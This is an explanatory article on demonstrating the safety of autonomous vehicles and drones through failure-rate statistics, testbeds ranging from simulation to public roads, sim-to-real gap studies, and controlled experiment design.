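# Testbeds, controlled experiments and shared incident data as evidence about the safety of autonomous systems

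## Why the safety of autonomous systems is hard to demonstrate

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Most autonomous systems that can injure people are also cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. A self-driving car uses signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) to steer and brake. A delivery drone holds its course in wind and picks a spot to lower its parcel. A surgical robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements is cyber-physical but not autonomous, though it becomes autonomous when it plans and places the stitches itself. Similarly, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, while driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, helps a human driver who stays responsible.

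An autonomous system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its designers intend it to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city when there is no snow, and a drone's might be daylight and light wind.

No autonomous system is absolutely safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. Demonstrating safety therefore largely means demonstrating a rate, the number of incidents divided by exposure. Incidents are events in which the system caused harm, contributed to it or came close to it; those that could have caused harm but did not are called near misses. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles, flight hours or operations.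 The rate is hard to demonstrate because a system good enough to put into service nearly always has no incidents to count.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without killing anyone. Let *r* be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and suppose that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean miles in a row is then (1 − r)^n, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−rn). A dangerous car can have a lucky run, so the tester wants a run so long that a car with failure rate *r* would manage it only one time in twenty:

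e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

After 3/*r* units of exposure without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *r*. Here, 95% confidence means that a car whose true rate is *r* or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A claim with 99% confidence requires 4.6/*r* units, as Ladkin (2015) explained to engineers who assess industrial software in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

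Under the rule, modest targets need few enough tests to be practical. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Three thousand realistic demands without a failure would support the claim that it meets this target, and a test rig can generate that many.

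Road deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to American traffic, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. The distances are manageable for more common harms. Demonstrating the human rate takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

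In aircraft flight control, the usual target is one failure per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running in parallel. Butler and Finelli made the same point for NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, the expected wait for the first failure among 10,000 copies on test was 114 years.

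These figures all assume that nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or from 275 million miles to roughly 435 million. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated. If the cars were 20% safer than people, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement at the usual level of confidence. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Human driving also gets safer over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test lasting decades would end up comparing autonomous cars with the drivers and cars of decades earlier.

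The industry Kalra and Paddock described had a few dozen test cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that came out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in their first example. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, as the Arizona news site tucson.com reported in *Data* (2026). A count of deaths that ignores fault has to include that crash. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities. Injuries are much more frequent, so the same mileage supports far firmer conclusions about them.

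### What the formula leaves out

The 3/r rule holds when the machine and its environment stay the same and every failure is noticed. Ladkin, who insists that assessors take these conditions literally, describes a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of failure-free hours without jamming would have revealed that dependence.

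The assumption that a system's decisions are independent of one another is also doubtful. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow or override a car's next move. Consecutive decisions share the same road and traffic, and often the same mistake, so they call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best". An hour in fog may contain thousands of decisions, but it is closer to a single test of driving in fog than to thousands of separate tests.

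Software updates make safety harder to demonstrate. Under a strict reading of the formula, the count of miles restarts with every release, because a different system drove the earlier miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. That is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is much weaker evidence that the next release is safe. Waymo treats the safety of each new release as a separate question, which it assesses before the release goes out.

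Repairs make the same problem harder. Operators of safety-critical software usually have to remove every fault they know of, so a failure during a test ends the test and changes the software being tested. Littlewood and Wright of City University in London ask how long the next failure-free run then has to be. Butler and Finelli tested whether extrapolating from past improvement could replace the long run. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs had cut one program's probability of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1%, and extended a fitted trend line to the aviation target. To reach it, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and at ten inputs a second the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

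A more promising reply is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Its makers have analysed hazards, tested parts and run simulations before it reaches a public road, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine this prior evidence with the miles driven. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a series of such replies to Kalra and Paddock. These replies use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend and then draws the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. But one of the researchers behind the approach conceded in December 2025, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on an engineers' mailing list, that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

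The same method gives some idea of how much evidence from old conditions adds to confidence in new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. They assume an assessor who is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios (traffic situations as they unfold). She is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, since difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, she can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would have done. This ratio of roughly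 eight to one depends on the assumed numbers. The case is also favourable, because the new season is probably easier and the software stays the same.

### Components that learn from examples

Long before machine learning, engineers working on aircraft software had to deal with failures too rare to measure reliably, and commercial aviation still became very safe. They wrote down what each component had to do, analysed how it could fail, and checked the finished part against that specification, rather than waiting for crashes to reveal faults.

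Machine learning weakens that route. A component that recognises pedestrians has no written rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Its specification, as the National Academies committee observed, is a set of training examples. If the examples include nobody in a wheelchair, the specification is incomplete, but there are no written requirements in which a reviewer could spot the omission. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce errors on the examples, which doesn't guarantee correct results on new inputs. Engineers can't find the gaps by reading those numbers. It is also difficult for the network to detect inputs unlike those it was trained on, which are certain to occur on public roads. Small changes to an input can cause errors too. In one demonstration, a change invisible to the human eye made a network label a school bus as an ostrich.

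The committee illustrated the gap between the two engineering cultures by comparing error rates. The best image-recognition algorithm it cited labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At ten pictures a second, that means a wrong label about every three seconds. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion, or 99.9999999% correct.

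The comparison is a little unfair because the first number is a share of pictures, while safety standards usually state the second per hour of operation. A wrong label in one frame also seldom causes a crash if the next frame is right. Correcting for these differences would still not close a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concluded that existing learning methods cannot close it alone. The rest of the system has to make up the difference, for instance with radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails, or with components that report their uncertainty so that the car can slow down.

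Redundancy, such as a second sensor, certainly makes systems safer, but it is hard to show by how much. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 1,000, together they miss one in a million, provided that their failures are independent. But both will miss a child hidden behind a van. Butler and Finelli raised this objection against systems that run several separately written programs and let them vote. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently at the levels of reliability in question.

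### Provoked and observed failures

If waiting for failures takes too long, engineers can try to cause them instead. A testbed is a physical, simulated or mixed environment where they can set the conditions and record the system's behaviour. In a controlled experiment, they vary chosen conditions and fix or randomise the rest, so that they can trace a difference in outcome to its cause. For example, they might send a dummy into the road in front of the same car, travelling at the same speed, sometimes in daylight and sometimes in the dark.

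A simple formula connects such tests to safety on the road. Divide driving into kinds of scenario. Let *f* be how often one kind occurs per mile, and *p* the probability that the car fails when it does. The overall failure rate is the sum of all the products:

r = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

In an invented case, a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car fails to avoid the child once in 1,000 such encounters. That scenario alone contributes one failure per 100 million miles, close to the overall death rate for human driving. By the 3/r rule, a tester can show that the failure rate per encounter is below one in 1,000 with 3,000 runs against a dummy without a failure. On public roads, 3,000 such encounters would take 300 million miles. The case for provoking failures, and for the accelerated testing that builds on it, rests on this difference.

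However, the tester learns only *p*. Provoking failures shows what the system does in a given scenario, and why. Records of real driving are needed to show how often that scenario occurs and to reveal any that nobody thought to include in the sum. A system can score perfectly on every listed scenario and still have a poor safety record if the list omits an important one or the dummy is too unlike a child.

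Observed failures show how often harm occurs in actual use, with the real mix of weather, streets and people. They also reveal scenarios that testers had not listed. Their causes are hard to establish, because many conditions in a real crash differ from normal operation at once and because the evidence depends heavily on what someone recorded. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that a monitor failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard, even a cautious assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Near misses are more common than crashes but harder to interpret. When a car brakes hard and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show whether the braking was necessary, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it.

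## Kinds of testbed and how far their results carry over to real use

If a car hits a dummy child once in 1,000 test runs, the tester has an estimate of *p*, the probability of failure in that scenario on the testbed. The estimate applies to the street only to the extent that the dummy, the road surface and the car's sensors behave in the test as they would there. Testbeds differ greatly in how much of the real system they contain, and engineers commonly rank them from pure simulation to supervised operation in public.

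### The ladder of testbeds

An autonomous system acts on what it senses, and its actions change what it senses next. If a car steers left, its camera has to show what lies to the left, which a recording cannot do. Most testbeds therefore form a closed loop, in which the software issues a command, the vehicle moves, and its new position determines the next sensor reading. A computer model can replace almost any part of that loop. Each substitution makes testing cheaper, safer or easier to repeat, but also assumes that the model is accurate.

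| Testbed | Real | Simulated | What testers control and measure | Failures it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation ("model in the loop") | Only the control method, as equations | Code, computer, vehicle and surroundings | Everything, including the true position of every object | Programming and timing errors; physics missing from the equations |
| Software in the loop | The control software | Computer, sensors, vehicle and surroundings | Everything, often with identical repeats | Faults in the real computer and sensors; missing physics |
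| Hardware in the loop | The software and the computer that runs it | Sensor signals, vehicle and surroundings | Every input to the computer, and its response | Faults in parts that the rig bypasses; missing physics |
| Small-scale vehicle | Software, sensors, motors and motion, in miniature | Sometimes obstacles or scenery | Layout, obstacles and lighting; position to the millimetre | Effects of full-size weight, speed, tyres and suspension |
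| Full-size track | Vehicle, road and the day's weather | Other road users, usually as dummies or virtual traffic | Order and timing of events, but not the weather | Situations that nobody stages; the habits of ordinary road users |
| Monitored public operation | Everything | Nothing | Area, hours and software release; whatever the sensors log | Failures too rare for the distance driven |

Using several kinds of testbed helps engineers locate a fault as well as notice it. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, describe an electric motor that has to turn to a set angle. A mistake in one matrix multiplication made the motor swing back and forth around its target, and running the controller every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05 produced similar swings. Running the same code without the hardware would show which fault was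 responsible, because only the coding mistake would still cause the swings.

A small-scale car costs little and can crash without hurting anyone, so researchers can test real sensors and motors in an ordinary room. Researchers mostly don't know whether its failures resemble those of a two-tonne car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Only one was designed to examine whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

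On a full-size track, regulators can stage something like a driving test. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, for example, set standard scenarios that a car has to pass before it gets type approval. On public roads, testers can't choose what happens in front of the car. A safety driver who takes over in time also ends the experiment before anyone sees what the car would have done.

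Some tests combine real and simulated parts. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives across an empty surface while its software receives entirely simulated images. In mixed reality, the car's own sensors stay on and a computer adds virtual obstacles to their output. Researchers have also used this method with a full-size car on a track. Because these labels are used loosely, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded separately for each study whether the road, the other road users, the sensing, the position estimate, the vehicle's motion and the control computer were real or simulated.

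### Mcity, a water rig and shared testbeds

Mcity, at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, is one of the best-known test tracks for automated cars. It opened in 2015 as a 32-acre mock town with city and suburban streets, traffic signals, a roundabout, pavements and building fronts. Roadside sensors and precise satellite positioning record where vehicles are, and radios let cars and signals exchange messages. The university's researchers have recorded ordinary traffic at junctions in Ann Arbor and use the recordings to make simulated road users behave like local ones. Researchers elsewhere can run tests at the site over the internet. They can rehearse these tests on Mcity's digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular system or place and checked against it. The Federal Aviation Administration designates separate test sites for drones across the United States.

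Some testbeds are for stationary machines. The University of Arizona has a small water rig in which a controller, running on a cheap single-board computer, switches a pump and reads flow sensors. Operators control the rig through supervisory software that uses a common industrial communication protocol. In *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)*, Dean, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe flooding the rig with junk network traffic at seven rates, five times each. At 5 megabits per second and above, the operator lost control of the rig every time. Because the pump and sensors are real, the researchers could study the effect on the water supply as well as on the network. But a rig with one pump cannot show how a fault would spread through a town's pipes.

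Dean and colleagues propose federating testbeds, which means joining separately owned facilities for a single experiment. They demonstrated this with a water rig in Arizona, supervisory software in Amazon's cloud and a computer in France that sent junk traffic. They propose sharing because testbeds are expensive. Each one needs equipment, space and technicians, and its builders usually design it for one research question. It then stands idle for much of its short working life, while technology advances and researchers elsewhere have no access to it.

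Under the proposal, each owner publishes a description of the testbed and rules about who may use it and when. A researcher picks several testbeds from a list. The system checks permission and availability, prepares each testbed and connects them through an encrypted private network. Owners can add a testbed without changing the ones already in the federation.

The main technical drawback of federation is delay. Messages took less than a millisecond to arrive when the equipment was in one building, but an average of 137 milliseconds across the federation. A water pump can tolerate that delay, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost two metres in that time, so a remote computer could not realistically handle its emergency braking. Remote users also cannot rewire valves or move sensors. Dean and colleagues gave the water rig the lowest of three grades for fidelity, partly because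 of the delay, and they have not yet tested the system with many simultaneous users. Federation looks best suited to slow processes and to work that can happen outside the control loop, such as monitoring.

### Ten faults in a small drone

Mandrioli and colleagues tested the assumption that each step up the ladder towards reality exposes more faults. They used the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone with publicly available hardware designs and software. It steadies itself with a motion sensor, a downward-facing camera that tracks the apparent movement of the floor, and a laser that measures height.

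They built four set-ups:

- **Model in the loop** used equations for both the drone and its controller.
- **Software in the loop** ran the drone's actual program on an emulator, which is software that imitates the drone's processor.
- **Hardware in the loop** ran the program on the drone's own processor and paused it every millisecond. During each pause, an outside computer read the motor commands, calculated one millisecond of flight and wrote the resulting sensor readings into the drone's memory.
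- **Real flight** used the complete drone.

The three simulated set-ups shared one model of the drone's physics, so differences between them had to come from somewhere else.

The researchers then inserted ten faults, one at a time. They took two from the manufacturer's records of solved bugs and designed the other eight to match types of fault that robot developers had described in surveys. In every test, the drone had ten seconds to climb to half a metre, move 20 centimetres in one direction, then move back and 20 centimetres to the side. To judge a flight, the researchers squared the drone's distance from its intended position and added up the results over time. They counted the flight as disturbed if the total was clearly higher than in a flight without faults. They left the model-in-the-loop set-up out of the comparison because it contains no drone software in which to insert faults.

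| Inserted fault | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command rounded down to zero; wrong starting position; inconsistent rotation data (3 faults) | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Scrambled readings from the motion sensor (2 faults) | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
| Internal clock at 800 ticks a second instead of 1,000 | Normal | Normal | Disturbed |
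| Two parts of the program using different units for the motor command | Disturbed | Disturbed | Normal |
| Changes to how the program times its calculations (2 faults) | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |
| Old values overwritten too early in a calculation | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Six of the ten faults disturbed the real flight. Software-in-the-loop testing exposed five of these, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which is supposed to be more realistic, exposed three. But the software set-up also produced three false alarms, while the hardware set-up produced one.

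Mandrioli and colleagues traced each discrepancy to its cause. The hardware set-up missed the scrambled readings because it wrote simulated readings directly into memory, bypassing the low-level code that contained the fault, which the emulator did run. Both simulated set-ups missed the slow clock because their physics was synchronized to the drone's own clock, so when the clock slowed down, simulated gravity slowed down with it. The emulator raised false alarms about timing because it did not represent the processor's timing accurately.

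Even real flight was an imperfect test. The motor variable did hold a wrong value during the real flight, but nothing in the normal program reads it, though a later update might. The overwritten values caused no visible problems anywhere because the drone constantly corrects its position, which also corrects for small errors in its calculations. The program still departed from its specification, so the mathematical guarantees behind the design no longer applied, and the drone might have failed in wind.

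Mandrioli and colleagues recommend making a set of testbeds as different from one another as possible, rather than making each one as realistic as possible. When testbeds rest on different assumptions, a fault missed in one is more likely to appear in another, and comparing the results helps locate its cause. This advice is persuasive for software faults, but the evidence comes from one drone and one flight plan, and some faults were missed because of how these particular testbeds were set up. Purpose-built test hardware that fed signals in through the processor's pins could have exposed the scrambled readings. All ten faults were in software, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in the physics model. For instance, the real drone wobbled at take-off in turbulence near the ground, which the model did not include.

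Simulation did not always save time, either. In a replication guide also called *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2025) write that one ten-second flight could take up to 12 hours on the emulator, while the hardware set-up needed less than a couple of hours.

### The same drive in simulation and on the floor

A simulator can give testers false confidence by missing failures that occur in reality, or raise false alarms by producing failures that do not. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems when they ran matching driving tests in simulation and on a physical car.

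The test car was a small open-source model with a camera and a depth sensor. It drove around an indoor track four metres across, while cameras in the corners of the room tracked its position. The car was tested with two driving programs. One was a neural network, trained on images from real laps of the track, that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used the depth sensor to detect obstacles, then planned a path around them. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

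| Program and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor program, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
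| Depth-sensor program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator greatly overstated the camera network's failure rate and understated the depth-sensor program's, so a developer who had used it to choose between them for that course would have picked the wrong one. In the unfamiliar room, it greatly understated the camera network's failure rate. No single correction factor could turn these simulated failure rates into real ones, because the error changes direction with the program and the place.

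The researchers attribute the mismatch between simulated and real results mainly to the sensors. The camera network had been trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked too different. The simulated depth sensor was unrealistically good. When the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. Its earlier failures had come from sensing, and the simulator did not reproduce them.

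There were few runs. If the camera network failed equally often in simulation and reality, a split as extreme as five out of five against none would occur about once in 126 experiments. For the depth-sensor program, the equivalent figure for four out of eight against none is about once in 13, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Mixed reality matched the real car's number of failures on every course, but it had an advantage because the car and most of what its sensors picked up were real. The simulator's graphics were also fairly crude. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems to a different degree, but they did not test this.

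In one study in the 2026 survey, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real, full-size vehicle. But the literature is stronger on ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality than on measuring what remains of it. In about 76% of the 235 studies, researchers tried to reduce some part of the gap. Only 61 studies measured more than one of the things that matter, such as sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in the survey that making a simulator more realistic in one respect does not establish that its tests will lead to the same conclusions as real ones.

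### Checking a simulator against a track

Developers cannot avoid the problem by testing only on tracks. Suppose that ten conditions matter, such as rain, the angle of the sun and the road surface, and that each has five settings. That gives nearly 10 million combinations, and at ten minutes per run, trying them all on one track would take about 186 years. The National Academies committee argues that physical sites alone can never cover enough conditions, and that developers also need accurate digital twins of the vehicle and its surroundings. Tracks are then particularly useful for checking that a twin's models match the real components.

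The committee gives the example of ghost objects in radar. Radar locates a car by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. Near a steel barrier, some of the waves bounce off the barrier on their way to the car and again on their way back. The radar then registers a second car at the mirror image of the first. If the real car is 30 metres straight ahead and the barrier runs parallel to the road four metres to the right, the ghost appears behind the barrier, about 31 metres away and 15 degrees to the right. A self-driving car might brake for a ghost, or learn to ignore echoes near barriers and miss a real object, and a simulator that doesn't model ghosts can't show either failure.

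One way to validate a radar model would run as follows:

1. On the track, park a car at measured distances beside a steel barrier. Drive a radar-equipped car towards it several times, recording every echo and the true positions of both cars.
2. Recreate the same layout in the simulator and generate simulated echoes.
3. Compare how often ghosts appear, where they appear, how strong they are and how long they last. Adjust the model using some of the track runs, and judge it on the others.
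4. Give the real and simulated echoes to the same driving software, and compare whether and when it decides to brake.

Engineers need to hold back some runs in the third step because a model will naturally agree with the measurements they used to adjust it. For the same reason, the 2026 survey distinguishes real data used to build a simulator from real data used to test it. The fourth step is necessary because a visible error in the echoes may not affect the car's decision, while a barely visible one may reverse it. Radar has received relatively little of this attention, with ten of the 235 studies dealing with radar alone, compared with 56 for cameras alone.

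Extrapolation remains a problem because developers want a digital twin mainly for conditions they cannot stage, and nobody has checked the twin in those conditions. A radar model that matches measurements beside a dry, straight barrier may be wrong about a wet, curved one. Engineers can reduce this risk by modelling the underlying physics instead of fitting a curve to the measurements, by choosing track tests at the edges of the range they care about, and by running more track tests whenever the twin predicts something surprising. The National Academies committee gives no measurements of how well validated twins predict results in new conditions, so its case for combining tracks and twins rests on the shortcomings of using either alone.

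### Failures that nobody imagined

A common objection to testbeds is that they reveal only the failures their builders imagined. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, also describes anticipating failures as a challenge, because robots work in such varied surroundings. Its example is a restaurant robot that must not run into people or exceed 0.8 metres per second. Testers can easily check both requirements, but they are less likely to think of a toddler climbing onto the robot's tray, and no test of the listed requirements would include that.

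The objection is strongest against simulation, which contains only what somebody has programmed, whereas physical testbeds also contain things that nobody put there on purpose. Before inserting any faults, Mandrioli and colleagues flew their drone 30 times with its normal software, and four of the flights crashed immediately for no apparent reason. They suspect that moving parts in the motion sensor sometimes stick, a problem that their simulated set-ups did not include. The model car in the driving experiment made wider turns to the left than to the right. Its digital twin did not reproduce this, probably because its builders had calibrated it on right turns.

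Even in simulation, an automated search can find dangerous combinations of ingredients, such as vehicles, pedestrians, speeds and weather, that no person would have written down. Builders still have to supply the ingredients, because the search can't add one that is missing. If the simulator contains no ghost objects, for example, the search can't find a failure that depends on one.

Real incidents can supply what testbeds lack. Thirteen studies in the 2026 survey dealt with how faithfully simulations recreate crashes. The National Academies committee proposes that an expert body regularly revise and randomise the official test scenarios to reflect recently discovered failures. Randomising them would also make it harder for developers to design a system around the test. The body would still learn of a new kind of failure only after it had happened to someone, and only if the operator reported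 it. The committee therefore also wants regulations requiring operators to report to an independent organisation any crash or near miss in which a system misinterpreted its surroundings.

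## Designing a controlled experiment on an autonomous system

Suppose a self-driving car brakes late for a pedestrian while driving towards a low sun on a winter morning. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that low sun can impair cameras and lidar, so the sun is a plausible cause. But the road is also cold, and the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat and steps out from behind a parked van. The engineers cannot tell from one incident which of these factors delayed the braking, so they need an experiment.

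### From a question to a test plan

The question "Does low sun make the car brake late?" is too vague to test. A testable hypothesis is that the car, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon, starts braking later for a pedestrian dummy when driving towards the sun than away from it.

A factor is a condition that the tester varies on purpose, and its levels are the settings it can take. The sun's direction is a factor with two levels, ahead of the car and behind it. A second factor is whether the dummy stands in plain view or steps out from behind a van. The tester keeps the car's speed, its software and the dummy's clothing fixed. Brake temperature and dirt on the lenses drift during the day, so the tester shuffles the order of the runs to keep the drift from coinciding with changes in either factor.

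Testers cannot randomise the position of the sun. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises planners to allow for such limits on randomisation in advance. On an east–west track, the car can drive towards the sun and away from it within the same hour, in nearly the same temperature and light. The scenery differs between the two directions, so the tester does half the runs in the morning and half in the evening, when the sun is at the other end of the track.

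The tester then chooses which outcome to measure. A collision matters most, but a yes-or-no result carries little information, because a miss by five centimetres counts the same as a miss by five metres. Impact speed shows how severe a collision was, but it is zero in every run without one. Time to collision is the distance to the pedestrian's path divided by the car's speed, and its smallest value during a run shows how close the car came to a collision. For a hypothesis about late braking, the natural measure is the time to collision when braking begins. The tester names this as the main outcome before the first run, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure shows an effect.

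The number of runs depends on how much identical runs differ. Say that in a pilot test the braking point varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and that the smallest difference worth detecting is also 0.3 seconds, or about four metres of road. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the usual formula gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3/0.3)² ≈ 16 runs at each level

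That makes 32 runs, eight for each combination of sun and van. The tester also needs a stopping rule, and the simplest is to stop after 32 runs, or earlier if a collision damages the car. If the tester instead checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they look significant, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The guidebook favours sequential testing, in which each round builds on the results so far. This can save many runs, but the tester must set a stricter threshold for each check in advance.

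### An interaction between sun and van

These invented results show the average time to collision when the car begins to brake:

| Dummy | Sun behind | Sun ahead | Effect of sun ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 2.6 s | 2.5 s | −0.1 s |
| From behind a van | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | −0.7 s |

In the bottom row with the sun ahead, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour starts to brake 0.8 seconds before it would reach the dummy. Even braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the dummy at about 22 kilometres per hour. A tester who changed one factor at a time, starting from the easiest case, would never run this combination. She would find that the sun shortens the time left for braking by 0.1 seconds and the van by 1.1, and would expect the two together to leave 1.4 seconds. The car needs to start braking about 1.0 second before it would reach the dummy, so she would wrongly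 conclude that it stops in time.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here it is −0.7 − (−0.1) = −0.6 seconds. Perhaps lidar and radar make up for a dazzled camera when they have had the dummy in view for a while, but not when it appears suddenly. With eight runs per combination, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from roughly −1.0 to −0.2 seconds, so the interaction is probably real but its size is uncertain. The sun's average effect over both rows is −0.4 seconds, which describes neither row well.

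A factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors, also needs fewer runs here. It takes 32 runs to estimate the two separate effects, because every run provides information about both factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 48 runs, 16 in each of three set-ups, to estimate them as precisely.

### Covering every pair

The saving doesn't last as factors are added. A third factor with two levels, such as a dry or wet road, doubles the number of combinations to eight, and ten such factors give 1,024. Ten factors with five levels each, as in the earlier test-track example, give nearly 10 million.

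A covering design keeps only enough runs for every pair of levels to appear together at least once. For three factors with two levels each, four runs are enough:

| Run | Sun | Dummy | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind | In plain view | Dry |
| 2 | Behind | From behind a van | Wet |
| 3 | Ahead | In plain view | Wet |
| 4 | Ahead | From behind a van | Dry |

The saving grows quickly because one run with ten factors tests 45 pairs of settings. In the example with nearly 10 million combinations, fewer than 50 runs can cover every pair.

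The fourth run would include the dangerous combination of sun and van. But if the car failed only when the road was also wet, all four runs could pass. A single run can also pass by luck. Covering designs are therefore good for finding suspicious combinations in few runs, perhaps in simulation, before a factorial experiment measures the effect. There is little evidence about which test methods find the most faults in practice. In *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz reviewed 195 studies and found that many had no rigorous measure of effectiveness and very few offered evidence from industry.

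### From a broad scenario to a concrete one

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo turn broad descriptions of traffic events into tests using a scheme from PEGASUS, a German research project. A broad description, such as "a car pulls out of a driveway", is called a functional scenario and covers thousands of different events. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by listing the quantities that matter and giving each a range. For example, the other car might pull out at 5 to 20 kilometres per hour when the self-driving car is 1.5 to 4 seconds away. A concrete scenario has one number for each quantity, such as 12 kilometres per hour and 2.3 seconds, so a machine can run it.

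Engineers leave out of a test whatever should not affect the result. When the test involves a car pulling out of a driveway into the nearest lane, Kusano and colleagues don't vary the number of lanes beyond the second. For the values they do vary, they take realistic ranges from crash records and recordings of ordinary driving. Simplification is risky because a real driver may hesitate halfway through a manoeuvre that the test describes with one constant speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this risk by running the same simulated drivers through recorded traffic events and through versions of those events reduced to a few numbers.

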